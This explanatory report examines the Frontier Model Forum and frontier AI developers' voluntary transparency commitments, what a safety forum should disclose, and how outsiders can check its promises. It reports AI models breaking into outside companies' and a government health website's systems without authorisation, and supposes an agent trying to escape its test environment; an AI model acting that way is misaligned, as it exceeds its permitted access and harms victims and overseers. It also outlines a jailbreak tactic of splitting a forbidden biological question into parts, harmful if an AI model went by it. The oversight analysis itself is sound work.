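# Transparency commitments of AI safety bodies and how outsiders can check them

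## Who makes the promises and who checks them

Companies that build advanced AI publicly promise to test new models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, warn one another of threats and let outsiders look at their work. They make some of these promises alone and others through bodies they founded with their competitors. A promise that no law required is a voluntary commitment, and usually no authority is responsible for making sure it is kept. Journalists, researchers, auditors and officials who try to do this must first work out who promised what.

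### The kinds of body

An industry safety forum is a body that AI companies set up and pay for to work together on safety. The best-known example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023. According to its website, its member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. Its mandates are to identify good practice and support standards, advance the science of AI safety and security, and help industry, government, academia and civil society share information on these subjects. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI was the only major developer outside the group in July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking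 the world*.

A self-regulatory organisation has more power. An industry runs it, but it writes rules for its members and can discipline them, with or without a public regulator above it. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which TechCentral describes as a private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business. The Frontier Model Forum's mandates give it no comparable power over Google or Meta. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are exploring an AI body modelled on FINRA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). People familiar with the plan told The Information, for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, that this Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start without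 government oversight.

Frontier developers are companies that build "frontier" models, the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the moment. For membership, the Forum uses a broader definition, covering any model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier developer. Like its main competitors, it publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them.

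An independent evaluator tests models or examines a developer's practices from outside the company. METR, a research non-profit, does both. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, for example, compares the safety frameworks that developers have published. Independent evaluators have no general right of access, so they mostly see what a developer agrees to show them.

Governments also have their own testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Meserole cites the institute's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a version of which solved a complex hacking exercise that the institute had built. An institute's role differs from a regulator's, though the two are easy to confuse because both are state bodies concerned with dangerous models. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, describes Australia's plans of November 2026, under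 which a new regulator would enforce the rules and the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. A good result in an institute's test is therefore evidence about a model but does not amount to regulatory approval.

### Transparency, verification and accountability

Suppose an AI safety body promises, "We will publish our test results." In March it posts a table on its website showing a new model's scores on ten tests for dangerous abilities.

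Transparency means giving outsiders the information they need to judge what a body does. The table provides some of that information. If the body also states which version of the model it tested, what each test measures and what score would have worried it, a competent reader can form an opinion, and the body has been reasonably transparent about its results.

The reader still has only the body's word for all of it. The staff may have run twelve tests and left two embarrassing ones out of the table, or they may have tested an earlier version of the model than the one customers are using. Verification means establishing whether a claim is true from evidence beyond the body's word. Here that would require the list of tests the staff had planned, the raw records of the runs, or a chance for somebody else to repeat the tests on the same model. How much of this is enough remains open. In September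 2026, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

Suppose the table is complete and correct, and the scores are alarming. The body releases the model anyway and publishes no table the following March. A newspaper may complain, but whether anything else happens depends on accountability, which means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. That could be a regulator that can issue fines, a customer who can cancel a contract, or an association that can expel a member. If nobody has that power, the body can publish honest results for years without having to answer for them.

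The three can also occur separately in other ways. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement might confirm every score in the table but report only to the company's directors, which verifies the scores without informing the public. Likewise, a regulator might penalise a company based on a file that nobody else ever sees.

Information sharing and incident reporting are two further terms that sound like transparency, but neither is aimed at the public, and both can leave outsiders with nothing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between them. Information sharing is the continuing and usually confidential exchange of safety findings, in several directions, among companies and others. An incident report is a one-way formal notice to an authority that a defined safety or security event has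 occurred, normally required by a law or an order. The Forum runs a public website and a separate private channel for threats and vulnerabilities. When it announced the agreement behind that channel, in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it restricted the sharing to member firms.

There are decent reasons for the secrecy. The material includes methods for getting round a model's safeguards, and publishing a working method would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. But the secrecy also lets a body truthfully say "we share safety information" while outsiders learn nothing they can use to judge it.

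### The forum's promises and its members' promises

Checking whether the Frontier Model Forum "keeps its promises" can mean checking whether the Forum does what it said it would do, or whether Google, OpenAI and its other member companies do what they each said they would do. Evidence on one of these questions is of surprisingly little use in answering the other.

The founding companies set out the Forum's own promises in a joint launch text, published on Google's site as *Frontier Model Forum*. The new organisation would develop and share a public library of tests and benchmarks, establish secure ways to pass on information about risks, and, over the coming months, set up an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives. The founders also planned to consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design. These are all promises to take specific actions, and much of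 the evidence should be public, such as a library that people can use and the names of the board members.

The members make a different kind of promise. Every member firm has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company names the severe risks it worries about and sets a capability threshold for each, which is a level of ability at which a model would call for closer scrutiny or stronger protection. It then tests its models and adds safeguards if a model has reached a threshold and could enable serious harm as it stands. Most of the evidence about whether a company followed these steps before a given release is inside the company.

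Suppose a Forum member, Company A, commits in its framework to test each new model for hacking skill and to hold back any model that scores above a stated threshold until safeguards are in place. Under pressure from a competitor, it skips the tests and releases a model. Company A has broken its promise, but the Forum has still held its workshops, issued its technical reports and kept its private channel running. The Forum has not broken a promise because it never promised that Company A would run the tests.

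The Forum's admission rules do not close this gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists what an applicant must do. It must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also give evidence that it has review processes that may lead it to delay or suspend a release, and that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations. Finally, it must commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. These requirements are serious, but they concern what a company has in place when it applies. The page does not mention later inspections or penalties for members that ignore their own guidelines, though a charter or private agreement might provide for either. The page also contains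 no commitment by the Forum to enforce its members' compliance, and it would be awkward to expect one because the members fund the Forum and sit on its board.

An industry forum has a fair reason not to police its members. In its 2026 brief on information sharing, the Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or harm to their competitive position. The same worry seems to apply to discipline by the forum itself. A company that has just found a hole in its safeguards will probably tell its competitors less about it if the forum can punish the company. But without such policing, membership is weak evidence of good behaviour, and any policing has to be done by someone else.

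Conversely, every member could fully follow its safety framework while the promised library or advisory board never appeared.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have not all made the same promises. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined six governments in a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing of their models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta had not signed. All four companies belong to the Forum. The first step in checking any promise is to establish who made it. It would be wrong to cite the Paris call as evidence that "the Forum has agreed to independent testing", because the Forum itself did not make the promise and at least two of its members had not signed.

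### How the question became pressing

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, in a text that Anthropic published as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023). METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks that same year, and the first such policy went into trial use in September. More developers followed, and METR's comparison came to cover twelve developers, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

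Within a few years there were many written commitments to hold the companies to, though some were vague. Outsiders cannot show that a company crossed a threshold it never stated. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks than before, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

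In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had got into the systems of three outside companies some months earlier. Nobody had authorised the break-ins, and those by Anthropic's models went unnoticed at the time.

Like many critics, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew of the break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what happened or required disclosure. They were writing in support of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would license outside organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.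 Their claim is somewhat too strong for the Hugging Face case. By their own account, Hugging Face's security team had spotted suspicious activity, and a victim that has spotted an intruder can go public by itself. The argument is much stronger for the Anthropic cases. If the company had not searched its records, or had kept quiet after searching them, it is hard to see who else would have found out. The companies disclosed these incidents voluntarily, after the fact. They were not required to give their accounts to anyone, and outsiders had no established way to verify them.

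Demands for scrutiny, and offers of it, soon followed. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with nearly the same access as the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. The critics Krywko interviewed doubted that these evaluators would stay impartial. Later that month six companies signed a White House accord that centres on internal controls and independent audits, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Representatives of 21 countries, soon joined by nine more, called for mandatory testing before release, enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks, and the sharing of serious incident reports between governments. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is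 one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

As reported, these demands and offers concern what companies must do or allow, not who should check an industry safety forum. The same is true of the Australian plan, which goes further than most. On 10 November the Australian government released the recommendations of a review into an OpenAI agent's infiltration of a government health website. It called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, and announced that it would legislate. According to Piper Alderman, the proposal would require frontier companies, among other things, to publish a safety framework, allow independent evaluation of their models and notify the government of incidents rapidly, with significant penalties for non-compliance. These commitments would then no longer be voluntary in Australia. The announcement did not include a draft law, a starting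 date or thresholds for which companies and models the rules would cover.

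## Decide what a safety body should disclose

Australia's planned law would set out what frontier companies must disclose. No law or published proposal appears to do the same for an industry safety forum, so anyone who wants to judge the Frontier Model Forum must first decide what it should publish. General principles do not help much. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, reasonably asks that any structure for governing AI be at least representative, transparent and accountable, but almost any forum could claim to be all three.

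*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, comes closest to specifying what a safety body should disclose, though it concerns a body with more power than the Forum. It responds to a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded standards body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Developers would submit their models voluntarily at first. Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say such a body should publish its ratings, share detailed findings only with the developer concerned, and classify the details of capabilities that bear on national security. They also want all funding for writing safety standards to come from outside the industry.

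Much of this does not apply to the Frontier Model Forum, whose mandates do not include rating its members' models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers outside auditors of companies, which are even less like a forum, but its requirement that auditors disclose their financial relationships suits a forum well.

### A list for a forum

A forum could publish the eight items below. Most are inferences from what a forum is for. If an item came from a proposal, the last column names that proposal.

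| Item | What the forum would publish | What an outsider could judge | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter and board | Full charter, voting rules, and a dated list of past and present board members with their employers | Whether member companies control the decisions | Inferred, from the concern of Nguyen and colleagues about boards |
| Income by payer | Each payer's name, yearly amount and conditions | How far the forum depends on one company | Adapted from Brundage and colleagues |
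| Admission and expulsion | Criteria, joining and leaving dates, number of refusals, reasons for expulsions | Whether membership is evidence of anything | Inferred |
| Progress on commitments | Original wording, due date, present state and evidence for each promise | Whether the forum did what it said | Inferred |
| Information exchanged | Number of items by category and period, number of contributing members, results | Whether members use the channel, and for what | Inferred |
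| Grants | Recipients, amounts, criteria, names of the selectors | Whether the money reaches independent work | Inferred |
| Dissent | Objections to published advice, with reasons | How much agreement lies behind the advice | Inferred |
| Corrections | A dated log of changes to claims and commitments | Whether the forum has reworded its promises | Adapted from Brundage and colleagues |

Income is a good example of why detail matters. The Frontier Model Forum already says that its members' fees fund it. That doesn't tell outsiders whether the companies pay equal shares or one of them pays half, and a company that pays half can do a lot of damage by leaving. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated those securities. The comparison fits the Forum less closely because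 it issues no ratings, but it does publish advice on good safety practice, and readers should know who paid for that advice.

A safety body should list everyone who has served on its board, including the jobs they held before and afterwards, rather than only the current members. Outsiders need this record to notice "composition drift", in which conflicts of interest among the public members pull a board away from public priorities. Nguyen and colleagues describe a continuing worry about such drift at FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, even though its public governors must outnumber industry representatives.

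A safety body need only publish how many applicants it rejected and which criteria they failed. Naming every rejected applicant would be unkind and probably unnecessary. When the body expels a member, it should publish the member's name, the date and the rule they broke. A body that has never expelled anyone may simply have careful members, so its record is hard to interpret without evidence of how they behaved.

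Progress reports need to quote the original wording of each promise, since a forum can easily report success against a weaker version. For example, the Forum's founders promised an advisory board in 2023. A useful entry on that promise would list the board's members and the date they first met, or give the date the Forum dropped the plan and the reason. Readers could not tell from a general statement of continued commitment whether the board exists.

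Outsiders could use counts of exchanged information to determine what the Frontier Model Forum's private channel is for. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information and used it to improve safety, but gave no figures. Two months later, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", the training of a rival model on their models' outputs in violation of their terms of service. The report relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed its part in the effort, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

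Preventing model copying has a safety argument behind it, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. It also serves a commercial interest, since US officials estimate that copying costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit. Without counts, outsiders cannot tell whether the channel is used mostly to warn about weapons or to protect revenue.

The Forum's agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These categories are not quite enough for disclosure, because distillation would probably count as a threat, alongside attempts to steal a model, and it should be reported separately. The agreement's limits on use are a better starting point for reporting results. Recipients may use the information in nine ways, including improving safeguards and planning for incidents, and the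 Forum could count how many items led to a change under each.

Submission counts are easy to inflate with trivial items, and a fall in the count may mean fewer problems or less trust. Disclosing the number of contributing members would help a little, since members are not exchanging information if one company submitted all forty items in a channel.

Grantees' names and grant amounts are easy to disclose. The Frontier Model Forum announced new grantees of its AI Safety Fund in December 2025. An outsider who suspects grants go to friendly researchers would also want to know how many people applied, who scored the applications, and whether a member company could veto a project.

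The Frontier Model Forum has already published some dissent, which may be what a forum would least like to disclose. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, its 2025 advice on reporting tests of biological abilities, records in footnotes a disagreement about the techniques testers use to get a model to perform at its best. Many experts wanted testers to publish those techniques, but there was not enough agreement to recommend it. The footnotes don't name anyone, but readers can still see that the recommendation is contested.

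Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A forum could follow this model for corrections by marking a claim as out of date and leaving the old text visible. If it silently rewords a commitment, only someone who kept a copy will know.

A forum that becomes a self-regulatory organisation should disclose more than these eight items. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described reports that the planned authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still unknown. Such a body should at least publish its draft standards, the comments it receives on them, and the names of auditors it certifies or removes. The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of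 2026 or early in 2027, which leaves time to write these duties into its charter.

### What developers report

Proposals for what AI developers should disclose are far more detailed than those for safety bodies, and several disclosure practices already exist. These practices differ in who receives the information and when, and people can easily mistake a company's compliance with one for compliance with another.

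A developer publishes its safety framework before the models it covers exist, and revises it as it sees fit. The framework is a plan, so it contains no results, but it often states which results the company will publish later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares these commitments across twelve developers. OpenAI committed to publishing, for major deployments, the scope of its testing, its evaluations of each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for deploying the model. Microsoft committed to publishing a model's capabilities, limitations, evaluations and risk classification, while taking care with hazardous details.

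In their frameworks as of December 2025, some companies also promised to share information with recipients other than the public. Anthropic promised to notify a government body if a model needed more than a stated level of protection, and to share worrying findings about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities with organisations such as AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon promised to share threat information with other developers, with government agencies and through the Forum. It scored 75% for this kind of sharing, while seven of the twelve developers scored 25% or less. These promises give outsiders another reason to want counts from the Forum, because its records are one of the few places to check whether a company has shared findings there as promised.

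A model report, or "system card", describes one model's safety test results and safeguards. The developer makes it public, ideally on the day of release. A card published a month late is still useful to researchers, but customers will already have chosen the model without it. In 2023, Google promised to publish reports for all significant new public releases, but the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) cited press reports that Google had broken that promise. CDT considers voluntary transparency inherently unstable because more capable models may earn more, so a company loses more money if preparing a report delays the release.

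System cards also vary in what they cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 index that scored major developers on information they had submitted themselves. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures against risk and 15% for the effects of a model after release. The last score is unsurprisingly low, since system cards are written at launch.

Periodic risk reports can fill that gap, because they cover a company over a year or a quarter and can include models that it uses only internally. The Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft issued in July for testing, covers public reporting by companies. It treats reporting as separate from managing risk, though a company's internal risk assessment can supply material for the report. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose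 reporting to investors through a standing section on AI strategy, governance, risk and dependencies in the annual report that American listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They would also add an item for AI incidents to the separate filing that companies use to report important events between annual reports.

False statements in securities filings can bring enforcement, unlike those in most blog posts. But a matter would have to be included only if it were "material", meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would care about it. A dangerous ability that had cost the company nothing might not qualify. Large private companies can also stay outside the system, and Strauss and colleagues want to reverse the 2012 changes that allow this.

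Incident reports go to an authority, usually by a legal deadline, so the public may never see them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed sharing safety information more broadly. All developers of frontier models could take part, including those that let anyone download their models. For example, a company experienced in attacking its own models to find weaknesses could help others design outside scrutiny.

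The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, begun in 2023, produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for the code. Developers voluntarily answer a common questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD publishes the answers, which participants are supposed to update every year. The common questions make companies easier to compare, but the answers are self-reported.

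None of these practices requires a company to disclose everything to the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that the commitments companies signed at the Seoul summit in 2024 combine public transparency with further detail for trusted actors, including the developers' home governments. The dispute is over which details should be public and which should go only to trusted actors, and the companies have four main arguments for withholding some of them.

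### Dangerous detail

The argument from danger is the strongest of the four. A report that explains how a model helped someone grow a pathogen could help someone else do the same. Even a vague report can create what specialists call an attention hazard, by drawing attention to an idea few people had considered. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the Forum publishes material there only after careful review by domain experts.

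In March 2025 the Forum turned this concern into a scheme with three tiers, covering reports of biological safety tests.

Tier 1 is public and includes the research question, the general method, the background of any human participants, the study's limitations and the main findings, such as the overall level of risk before and after safeguards. Results on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, should be published in full. Tier 2 is for trusted networks of government agencies, researchers, other developers and key suppliers, who may see detailed methods, detailed interpretations of the results, and fully specified threat models, which set out how someone might cause harm. Tier 3 is private and covers specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets. It should go only to those who need it in order to act, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national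 security agency. A vulnerability can be disclosed more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as twelve months.

The tier can also change with the result. A finding that would normally be public becomes restricted if it confirms a new biological threat or reveals an exploitable weakness. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can test the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

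It is sensible to withhold details that could help someone cause harm. But the public may then learn the least about the most dangerous models, and must take more on trust when the stakes are highest. Confidential outside review is therefore more necessary in these cases.

The danger of disclosure is no reason for a forum to withhold its board's voting rules, its members' fees or the fate of a promised library. The case for withholding counts of vulnerabilities is stronger. Under the three-tier scheme, the bare fact that some model is open to exploitation belongs in Tier 2, even without the model's name or the method. Read strictly, that would keep even a total for all members from the public. But the Frontier Model Forum has already announced that members exchanged collections of "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and saying how many there were would tell an attacker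 very little more.

Dates need more care, because attackers who read "Reported in March, not yet repaired" learn that it is worth searching for the flaw now. A forum can withhold the date until the flaw is repaired, then publish it.

### Trade secrets and competition law

Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. For company audits, they propose publishing a summary or a redacted report and giving the full text to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Developers have good reason to protect their training methods, and private test questions also need protection because developers could train their models on leaked questions, which would make the scores mean little.

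A forum's quarterly total reveals neither of these things. A table broken down by company might be more awkward, because customers could take a high number to mean a weak product when the company might just as well be looking harder for flaws. That is a reason to withhold the breakdown, at least at first, but still publish the total and the number of contributing companies.

Rivals who discuss prices, output or launch dates may be breaking competition law, and a conversation between AI companies about delaying a dangerous model could come close to that. The Frontier Model Forum says it built its legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust rules. The antitrust risk is a good reason to restrict what members tell one another, but not to keep the public from knowing how often they exchange information and on what subjects. If outsiders could see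 the categories of information exchanged and the rules for exchanging it, they could better tell whether members were using a safety channel to coordinate their business.

Detailed, current figures are an exception. If a forum published each member's testing schedule, competitors could work out one another's release plans. Quarterly totals published some months later avoid most of that risk.

### Candour and the duty to report

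The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief on information sharing relies mainly on the argument about trust and candour. It uses that argument to separate information sharing, which serves learning and prevention, from incident reporting, which serves an authority's oversight. The brief also distinguishes both from incident response, the urgent work of containing and recovering from the damage. The developer's own technical, legal and security teams usually lead the response, with help from outside specialists or government agencies in serious cases.

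A duty to report is not enough, because the authority that receives a report may have nobody able to act on it. The Forum wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, since many minor reports could hide the serious ones. Companies would share near misses voluntarily. For example, if an AI agent tried to leave its test environment and failed, the company might tell other Forum members, but no authority would hear of it.

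That is defensible for one failed attempt. If the same thing happened at five companies in a month, the pattern would matter, and perhaps only the Forum's members could see it. Public counts of near misses would make the Forum's preference for narrow reporting rules much easier to accept.

The brief also argues that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report it, because companies will rationally share less if taking part in an exchange exposes them to reporting requirements. Whether this is right depends on what triggers the duty. Suppose Company A's agent breaks into a clinic's network on Monday, and Company A warns the other members through a forum on Tuesday. If the warning creates the duty to notify a regulator, the company has a reason not to send it. But the company gains nothing by staying silent if the break-in already created the duty. The Forum's argument is a good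 one against rules triggered by sharing, but it does not justify exempting a break-in from reporting just because the company has told its competitors.

Company A's lawyers may still advise against sending the message, because it might later be used to prove what the company knew and when. Lawmakers could restrict the use of such messages as evidence while keeping the event itself reportable. That would put the clinic at a disadvantage if it wanted to use the message in court. How much members currently hold back is unknown, because the Forum's brief offers an argument but no data. The Forum also represents companies that would have to report, so its argument deserves close scrutiny but shouldn't be dismissed for that reason.

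The Frontier Model Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause of an incident, because such deadlines produce unreliable reports. Splitting the report in two would meet this objection. The company could first report what happened, when, and who was affected, and explain why it happened later.

A forum can publish the number of reports its members share without discouraging candour, because a total without company names exposes no member to a penalty. With so few members, an observer might sometimes guess which company was behind an unusual figure, and the forum could then combine two quarters. Publishing outcomes is even safer. A statement such as "Members changed their safeguards after nine of the fourteen reports" embarrasses nobody, and it would give the public its first way to judge whether the exchange does any good.

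### Sorting one finding

In an invented case, testers at Company B find on 3 March that a user can get round its model's biological safeguards by splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. The model is already on sale. Company B tells its forum on 5 March, and two other members find the same weakness in their own models. The last of the three companies finishes its repair on 20 May.

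| Detail | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The exact prompts and the pathogen | Affected developers, evaluators and security agencies | Trusted experts if they need it, never the public |
| The models' names | Affected developers, evaluators and security agencies | Public |
| The fact that splitting questions can defeat a safeguard | Affected developers, evaluators and security agencies | Public in general terms, if experts judge it safe |
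| One more vulnerability in the quarterly total | Public, without a subject or company | Public, under "biological" |
| Dates of discovery, sharing and repair | Withheld | Public |
| Number of members affected, and the outcome | Withheld | Public: three affected, three repaired |

The row for the models' names is the hardest to decide, because the three-tier scheme supports both publishing and withholding them. The Frontier Model Forum advises naming a tested model if it is already publicly available, partly so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. It also advises against publishing that a particular model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Company B's model fits both descriptions. Withholding the name until the flaw is fixed seems better, since the three developers already know about the flaw and outside experts can reach them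 through the trusted network.

After 20 May, a reader who knows none of the prompts can see that Company B warned its competitors within two days and that the last repair took eleven weeks, and can ask why the companies kept the models on sale in the meantime. If one company had never made the repair, reaching the scheme's suggested limit of twelve months would justify publishing the company's name and the date it learned of the flaw, but not the prompts.

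## Check a forum's promises against the public record

Outsiders can check many of a forum's promises without its help, because the promises were made in public and most of the results should be public too. The work is largely clerical and relies on web archives and tax returns. The Frontier Model Forum is a good test case because it has made dated promises since 2023 and has published enough for outsiders to rate it well on some and badly on others.

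### How to test a promise

A checker first collects every dated statement in which the forum made a commitment. Press releases usually keep their wording, but web pages change without notice, so the checker also needs old copies from an archive such as the Wayback Machine. News reports can independently establish when a promise was made. Reuters (2023) reported on 25 October 2023 that the Forum would create an advisory board in the coming months, so that promise would stay on record even if the Forum deleted its own announcement.

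A saved copy of a page shows what it contained on a certain day, but not when somebody wrote it. In May 2024 the Frontier Model Forum still had a page announcing consultations with civil society and governments "in the coming weeks", a phrase from the July 2023 launch text that probably nobody had updated. However, the launch text that Anthropic (2023) posted had the founders consulting on "the design of the Forum", while the later page had "the work of the Forum". The change may be innocent, since the Forum already had a design by then, but a checker should assess the promise as originally worded.

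The next step is to rewrite each statement so that it names who will act, what they will deliver, by when, and what evidence would show whether they delivered it. If the statement gives no date, the checker should choose a generous deadline before searching, such as twelve months for "over the coming months", because someone who already knows the answer can pick the deadline that produces the grade they want. The verb also matters, since "will" commits a forum to a result and "aim to" only to an attempt.

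Here are rewritten versions of five of the Forum's promises. The AI Safety Fund pays for outside research. "Dual-use prompts" are requests to a model that could serve harmless or harmful ends.

| Who acts | What they will deliver | By when | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum | A public library of tests and benchmarks for frontier models | July 2024, from "over the coming year" | A place where anyone can get the tests |
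| The Forum | An advisory board of people with varied backgrounds, to help guide strategy | July 2024, from "over the coming months" | Members' names and the date they first met |
| The Forum | A secure way for companies, governments and others to share safety information | July 2024, from "over the coming year" | An agreement, the kinds of participant, and figures on use |
| The AI Safety Fund | A public announcement of its first grants | July 2024 | A dated list of recipients |
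| The Forum | More information about its resources on dual-use prompts | End of 2026, from "later this year" | The resources, or a description of them |

A checker should search wherever evidence would appear if the forum had kept its promise, including other people's websites. A professor who joins an advisory board usually mentions it in a biography, and a university that wins a grant announces it. The checker should look just as hard for a statement that the forum changed its plans, and should log where and when they looked.

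Each promise whose deadline has passed then gets one of four grades. It is "kept" if the deliverable exists as described and arrived on time, and "partly kept" if the deliverable came late or is narrower than the forum promised. It is "not kept" if the forum's own words show that it delivered nothing, or if there is no trace of the deliverable where a trace would be easy to see. It is "not determinable" if the evidence would be private whether or not the forum delivered.

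The last two grades are easy to confuse. The lack of a public record is evidence of failure only if success would have left one. A board of well-known outsiders would be hard to miss, but a private warning about a weakness in a model might leave no public trace. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, published in November 2026, included supportive quotations from five of the six member companies but none from Meta. The Forum had not promised a quotation from every member, and a slow press office would explain the gap as well as an objection from Meta would.

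Before publishing any grade, the checker should send it to the forum and allow time for a reply, because the forum may have evidence it hasn't published.

### Briefs, reports and the promised library

In August 2024 the Frontier Model Forum said it aimed to work out the common elements of safety frameworks and publish them. It kept that promise by publishing a brief on the components of such frameworks ten weeks later, on 8 November, and another on thresholds the following February.

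The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed twelve issue briefs and four technical reports by autumn 2025. The technical reports, published between April and August that year, cover how to assess dangerous capabilities, how to classify risks and set thresholds, which safeguards to use, and how outside assessments work. The Forum's *Annual Report*, which covers the 2024 and 2025 financial years, calls the series the most comprehensive resource to date on managing frontier AI risk. This is the Forum's opinion of its own work, but anyone can read the reports and judge for themselves. The output is respectable for an organisation that had no employee besides its director until March 2024.

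The Forum has continued to publish since then. Its November 2026 framework rates "jailbreaks" that could help with cyberattacks. Each jailbreak gets four scores, for how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The Forum invited public comments until 21 December. It also promised to keep testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, but it set no date and did not promise to publish the results.

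The promised library is harder to grade, partly because the founders described it in two ways. Near the top of the launch text, they call it a "public library of solutions" to support good practice. Further down, they call it a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks, which is the description the table above uses. The briefs and reports fit the first description fairly well but not the second, because papers about how to test a model are not themselves evaluations or benchmarks.

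Some tests do exist. The AI Safety Fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that the biosecurity group SecureBio developed to measure whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. According to the annual report, safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain it. A second grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and the annual report described their release as pending a review of the hazards. The Forum has therefore helped to pay for tests that some people can get, but it has not assembled a collection that anyone can use, though there are good reasons not to put such material on an open website. "Partly kept" seems right. A grader who relied on the "library of solutions" wording could defend "kept", which is a reason to show the wording alongside the grade.

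### The advisory board

The Frontier Model Forum's founders promised an advisory board at the launch in July 2023, and again on 25 October in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Both times, they said the board would help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities and would be set up "over the coming months".

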